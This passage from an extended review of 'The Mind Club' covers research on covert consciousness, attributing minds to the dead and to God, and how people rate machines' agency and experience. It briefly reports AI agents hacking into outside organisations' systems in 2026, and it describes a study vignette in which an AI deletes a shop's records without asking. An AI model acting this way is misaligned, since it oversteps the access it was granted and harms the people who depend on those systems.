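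*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) is the largest study so far. Researchers tested patients at six centres with functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. Of 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on at least one test. Of the 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, only 38% responded on at least one test, which suggests that the tests miss many conscious people.

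The 25% figure covers patients in a *minimally conscious state* as well as vegetative patients. Minimally conscious patients, who show some sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, made up about half of the 60. Among patients diagnosed with coma or vegetative state, the published percentages imply a rate of about 20%. The study's patients were not a representative sample, and the rate at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%.

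Some positive results may also be false. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) applied ten published methods to EEG recordings from patients who hadn't been asked to do anything. Three methods classified 14–23% of these patients as following commands, and the other seven classified 0–7%. Bodien and colleagues' centres used a variety of methods, and 13 of their 60 positive patients had only an EEG, so the true rate could be lower than 25%. It could also be higher, because the tests miss many conscious patients. The false positives don't affect the 2006 case, because Owen and colleagues used MRI.

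The case bears directly on the book's thesis because the people around the woman perceived no mind in her, although she could follow instructions. Their perception shaped her treatment but was mistaken. Following instructions requires memory and self-control, which the book classes as agency. It is reasonable to infer that she could also feel pain, but the scan didn't measure that.

Hawkins argues that clinicians should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious even when a scan shows no sign of it, since treating a conscious person as mindless is worse than making the opposite mistake. On this view, doctors should consider pain relief for all such patients. Hawkins acknowledges that sedating drugs can make a patient less alert and interfere with rehabilitation. Still, the presumption seems right because the tests miss so many conscious patients.

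### The dead

Wegner and Gray call it paradoxical to imagine one's own dead mind, because a person would have to perceive a state in which she perceives nothing. If she pictures darkness and silence, she is still picturing someone who experiences them. This may be one reason many people find it natural to think they will somehow continue after death.

The paradox is only a limit on imagination. People can't imagine dreamless sleep from the inside either, but they accept that it happens. The paradox also applies only to oneself, since anyone can picture a friend's body without a mind in it.

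When people think about someone else who has died, they seem to picture the mind as it was just before death. Gray told UNC Research that participants in his laboratory attributed more mind to a dead person who had had ALS, which damages the body, than to one who had had Alzheimer's disease, which damages the mind. Cameron Doyle and Gray later reported in *How People Perceive the Minds of the Dead* (2020) that people attribute more mind to someone who was conscious at the moment of death than to someone who was not, such as a patient in a coma.

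The problem that Gomes and colleagues found may apply here too. If a question doesn't make clear that it is about the person after death, some participants will describe the last months of life, when the Alzheimer's patient did have less memory and understanding. When the question was clear, Gomes and colleagues' participants mostly denied that the dead David had a mind. Those who believed more strongly in life after death tended to attribute more mind to him, with a correlation of 0.65. The state of a person's mind just before death may therefore affect judgments mainly among people who already think that something survives.

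People don't need to believe in an afterlife to say that a grandmother would approve of something, or to feel bound by what she would have wanted. They are using their memory of how she thought, and can do so even if they believe she no longer thinks anything.

Gray's team also tried to make people sense a ghost by lighting candles, dimming the lights, playing creepy music and rigging a picture frame to fall off the wall. Gray told UNC Research that many participants became convinced a supernatural force was in the room. This fits the idea that people look for a mind behind events they can't explain, but the music and candles had also suggested a supernatural one.

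### God

God scored high on agency and low on experience in the 2007 survey, partly because of the questions it asked. Hunger, pain and fear weigh heavily in the experience score, and a being without a body is unlikely to be hungry. Many believers think God loves them or is angry about sin, so a low score doesn't mean they see God as unfeeling.

Gray and Wegner explained the profile in *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010). If dyadic morality is right, people who suffer with no human to blame will look for another agent, and God is an obvious candidate. In one experiment, participants read about a family picnicking in a valley when the water suddenly rose. The flood either ruined their lunch or drowned them, and the story either blamed a dam worker or did not. Participants attributed the event to God most when the family died and no human was to blame.

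Gray and Wegner also found that belief in God was stronger in American states with more suffering. That is weaker evidence, since states differ in many other ways and religion could affect living conditions.

The book also cites reactions to Hurricane Katrina. The mayor of New Orleans, Ray Nagin, spoke of God's wrath, and the television preacher Pat Robertson suggested that the city was being punished for America's abortion policy. Wegner and Gray think that attributing a disaster to God gives people a sense of control.

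Most Americans don't explain suffering this way, at least when asked directly. The Harvard Gazette's *In a country shadowed by death, God gets a pass* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 6,485 American adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. The vast majority blamed chance or other people for suffering, and more than 80% agreed at least somewhat that "sometimes bad things just happen". Nagin and Robertson are therefore poor examples of what people usually think. The survey is still consistent with the flood experiment, which showed only that people bring in God more in some circumstances than in others.

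Believers also tend to assign God their own moral views. Nicholas Epley and colleagues (2009) asked people for their own positions on issues such as abortion and the death penalty, and for the positions they thought God and various other people held. Participants' own views matched the views they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to others. This could be because believers take their opinions from their religion, so the researchers also had participants write or deliver speeches that shifted their own opinions. Their estimates of God's opinions shifted in the same direction, while their estimates of other people's did not.

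Wegner and Gray also claim that, historically, larger societies have had more powerful and more moralizing gods. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan had developed the theory behind this claim. People in a small group know one another and can punish cheats themselves, but people in a city of strangers can't. They may still behave better if they believe that a god is watching and will punish them. Wegner and Gray write that "the threat of hell makes people moral". Societies with such gods could then cooperate on a larger scale and grow.

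In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used a database of 414 societies from the past 10,000 years to test whether moralizing gods appeared before or after societies became large and complex. They concluded that the gods generally appeared after, so belief in them could not have caused the growth. Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that Whitehouse's team had counted a society as having no moralizing god whenever the data were missing, which was the case for about 60% of the data points.

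Early societies, especially those without writing, left few records of their beliefs. Counting every gap in the records as a "no" therefore makes moralizing gods seem to appear late, at about the time when people began to write. When Beheim and colleagues handled the gaps differently, the original conclusion no longer held. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021, but they have since published new analyses and maintain that moralizing gods came after societies grew.

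The dispute is about whether large societies or moralizing gods came first. Both sides accept that large societies are more likely to have moralizing gods, so the book's claim about size is fairly safe. Its claim that fear of punishment makes people moral needs different evidence, because knowing which came first would not show why people in those societies behaved as they did.

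## Whether machines can join

People see machines much as they see God, as better at thinking than at feeling. Kismet, the robot in the 2007 survey, is a mechanical head that engineers at MIT built in the 1990s. It responds to people with facial expressions by moving its eyes, ears and lips, but respondents still saw very little capacity for experience in it.

According to *The Mind Club*, people readily credit machines with the ability to think but mostly not with the ability to feel. This describes how people see machines and leaves open whether any machine feels.

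The chapter on machines also covers people who take life-size dolls as partners. A doll does nothing, so its owner has to imagine its thoughts and affection. Robots can do more, but Wegner and Gray still consider them poor lovers. Their theory suggests this is because people want a partner who enjoys their company, and they doubt that a machine enjoys anything.

In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) had 46 people, recruited at places such as fairs and a museum, each chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion on the chatbot app Replika. Beforehand, half read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", and half read that there was no mind or emotion behind it. The first group found it somewhat easier to feel in tune with Jackie, but both groups rated Jackie low as a companion.

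People who already thought AI could feel were more likely to see Jackie as someone to bond with, while those who already thought AI could plan and reason were more likely to see Jackie as a source of inspiration or self-improvement. This fits the idea that closeness depends on believing the other can feel, but it is only suggestive because the sample was small and the two kinds of companionship were closely correlated (0.78).

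### What makes a machine seem to have a mind

According to Publishers Weekly, Wegner and Gray observe that people tend to humanize technology when it isn't working. A driver can predict what her car will do while it works, so she rarely thinks about what it wants. When it won't start, she needs an explanation, and the explanations people know best involve wishes and intentions.

In 2010, Adam Waytz and colleagues tested whether people see more mind in machines when they want to understand or predict them. In a survey, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computers seemed to have minds of their own. People who think of computers this way might also remember more failures, so the researchers ran experiments too. Participants saw more mind in gadgets when they read that the gadgets were unpredictable. They also saw more mind in a robot when they could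 earn money by predicting its behaviour, which suggests that wanting to understand a machine can be enough to make people see more mind in it.

Carey Morewedge, Jesse Preston and Wegner also found in 2007 that people attribute more mind to animals, robots and animated figures that move at about human speed than to those that move much faster or slower. People may therefore underrate a being that acts on a different timescale, whatever it can do.

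Chatbots have both features, since they reply at the pace of a conversation and users can't predict exactly what they will write. This suggests that people will see more mind in a chatbot after using it. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, cite an experiment in which ratings of ChatGPT's agency and experience both rose after people saw its responses to three short prompts.

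Banks and Li's results are less clear. They compared participants' ratings of AI in general before the chat with their ratings of Jackie afterwards, on a seven-point scale. Participants who had read that Jackie was mindless rated Jackie 0.22 points higher than AI in general on agency and 0.22 lower on experience. The others rated Jackie 0.52 higher on agency and 0.11 higher on experience. These differences are small, and people may simply think that Jackie differs from other AI.

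### The uncanny valley

The *uncanny valley* is the unease people feel at robots or figures that look almost human. Many explanations concern appearance, such as a mismatch between lifelike skin and lifeless eyes. Wegner and Gray propose instead that a human-like face makes a robot seem able to feel, which disturbs people because they think machines can't.

The idea comes from three experiments in Gray and Wegner's *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012). In the first, participants watched a video of a robot filmed either from the front, showing its human-like face, or from behind, showing its electronics. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy and credited the robot with more experience. Perceived experience, but not perceived agency, statistically accounted for the unease. But the face could have separately caused both the unease and the perception of experience.

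The second experiment didn't use a face. Participants read about a computer and found it more unnerving if it could feel than if it could plan and act. In the third, they found a man who couldn't feel creepier than one who couldn't plan, which explains the "zombies" in the paper's title. Gray and Wegner concluded that people regard feeling as essential to humans and foreign to machines, so both a feeling computer and an unfeeling man disturb them.

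Karl MacDorman challenged this account in a 2024 paper, *Does mind perception explain the uncanny valley?* He objected that the evidence relied on verbal descriptions of robots. Someone who reads that a computer can feel may well find the idea disturbing, but that idea might not occur to someone looking at a lifelike robot. MacDorman also ran an experiment in which he led people to ascribe more sentience to robots. If perceived feeling caused the eeriness, these people should have found the robots eerier, but they didn't.

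MacDorman's objection about descriptions doesn't apply to the video experiment, in which participants saw a real robot, but that experiment can't separate the effect of the robot's face from the effect of perceived feeling. The computer experiment can separate the two, but nothing in it looks human, so it isn't really about the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner showed that people find the idea of a machine with feelings unsettling, but it is doubtful whether this is why human-like robots are unsettling to look at.

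Aspects of a machine's mind other than perceived feeling also bother people. In two experiments with 335 and 536 participants, *Mind Reading Machines* found that people considered robots that detect thoughts eerier than robots that detect emotions, possibly because they worried about their privacy. These experiments also used written descriptions, so MacDorman's objection applies to them.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) studied threat, which is related to eeriness but different from it. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did, which suggests that people fear what a machine might do more than what it might feel. The effect of sentience on threat was inconsistent.

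### How people rate AI systems

Ladak and colleagues applied the book's two dimensions to a much wider range of machines than the 2007 survey, whose only machine was Kismet. They recruited 975 people in the United States, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity, to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a plate to an adult human. Each participant saw about half of the entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered eight questions about each on a scale from 0 to 100.

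Two questions measured agency (planning and self-control) and two measured experience (pain and pleasure). Another two measured *moral agency*, asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. The last two measured *moral patiency*, asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves. The table gives average ratings.

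| | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

Jennie is a companion robot puppy, Cicero is a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, Roomba is a vacuum cleaner, and the Tesla is a car with the Full Self-Driving system.

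The ratings fit the book's account of the two clubs. Cicero's agency rating was statistically indistinguishable from a chicken's or a toddler's, so people credit some machines with a degree of planning and self-control. But ChatGPT's experience rating was no different from a rock's, and even Jennie's was far below an ant's.

The theory also says that a being's status as a moral patient depends on its perceived experience, and the AI ratings support this. Participants who gave an AI 10 more points for experience gave it about 4.3 more for moral patiency, while those who gave it 10 more for agency gave it only 2 more. Pauketat and colleagues' experiments suggest the relationship is causal, because describing an AI as sentient increased moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did.

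The link between agency and responsibility is weaker. Among AIs, a score 10 points higher for agency went with 2.8 more points for moral agency, and a score 10 points higher for experience went with almost as many, 2.6. For other entities, experience made no difference to moral agency once the researchers had allowed for perceived agency. Perhaps people hold a machine responsible to the extent that it seems like a person overall. The two dimensions together explained only 11% of the variation in the AIs' moral agency and 18% in their moral patiency.

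The Tesla is the clearest exception to the theory. People rated it equal to a chimpanzee on moral agency, although Cicero had the highest mental agency rating among the AIs. Cicero was rated above only two other systems on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people were thinking about the harm each system could do, since a car can kill someone and a board-game program can't. They also mention a general dislike of machines making moral decisions, which Gray and Yochanan Bigman documented in 2018.

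The wording of the questions may have contributed to the results. When asked how wrong it would be for a car to harm a person, some participants may have thought about how terrible a crash is, whether or not the car has a mind, and others may have thought about the manufacturer. Additional analysis by Ladak and colleagues suggests that this doesn't explain the results, but they acknowledge that the questions can't fully separate a system from the people behind it.

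Perceived feeling is evidently one of several reasons for moral concern. Participants thought a river had hardly any mind, but they gave it much more moral concern than any AI, perhaps because people and wildlife depend on rivers. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency all have physical bodies, and one of them is the Tesla, which people might not want to damage because it is expensive.

### Whether machines seem more minded than they did

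The systems in Ladak and colleagues' study are now old. Participants read that ChatGPT could hold a conversation and answer questions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' computer systems. People who know that AI can do such things might give it more credit for planning.

The evidence doesn't show a clear rise in how much agency people attribute to AI. Banks and Li's participants rated AI in general at 4.24 out of 7 for agency before they met Jackie, just above the midpoint, while every AI in Ladak and colleagues' study scored below 40 out of 100. But Banks and Li used more of the 2007 capacities, including memory and communication, which people probably attribute to computers more readily than self-control. Their sample of 46 is also too small to establish a trend.

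People have continued to rate machines low on experience. In 2007 Kismet scored about as high on experience as the dead woman. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, 199 Americans with university degrees answered Ladak and colleagues' questions about the AI systems they use, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Of these participants, 66% gave the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure, though Americans without degrees might answer differently. Banks and Li's participants rated AI's experience at an average of 2.31 out of 7.

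Nguyen and colleagues were mainly interested in blame. Each participant acted as a juror in two fictional cases, dividing the fault for an accident among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Seeing more agency or experience in AI correlated only weakly with blaming it (0.12 and 0.11), and both correlations could be due to chance.

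The AI's actions seem to have mattered more. Jurors assigned it some fault in 37% of verdicts when it had deleted a shop's records without asking, but in only 10% when it had suggested a safe diet and someone fell ill after combining the diet with fasting. This result counts against the view that perceived agency drives blame, though the test was imperfect. Participants rated the AI they use in daily life, not the one in the story, and their instructions defined fault in terms of carelessness, causation and foreseeability.

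The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, jurors moved at least part of its share of the blame to the user or the victim instead of giving all of it to the company. Often they only scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27% of verdicts the user or victim received more than a proportional increase. Treating a machine as a moral agent can therefore cost other people money, even if nobody thinks the machine has much of a mind.

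For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues directly asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 how likely it was that AI had experiences. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because some respondents thought it quite likely. For 2100, the medians rose to 60% and 70%. The question covered seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, so it was broader than the book's idea of feeling.

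In a study of 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* found that perceived experience better predicted whether people thought AI was conscious now, while perceived agency better predicted whether they thought it would become conscious. People may expect machines to feel in the future because they expect them to do more. If so, they may see thinking as a step towards feeling.

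Most of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey also believed that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, whereas most AI researchers did not. As AI takes on such work, people will have to accept that it has feelings or abandon that belief. An early sign that they may abandon it is that participants in a study by Ladak and colleagues thought Wysa, a chatbot that offers emotional support and therapeutic techniques, felt very little.

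People might not give much protection even to a machine they believed could feel. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to suppose they were confident that an AI had subjective experience. Strong majorities of both groups said the AI should be accountable for its actions and treat others well. Support for protecting its welfare was much lower than for protecting animals, and closer to the level for protecting businesses.
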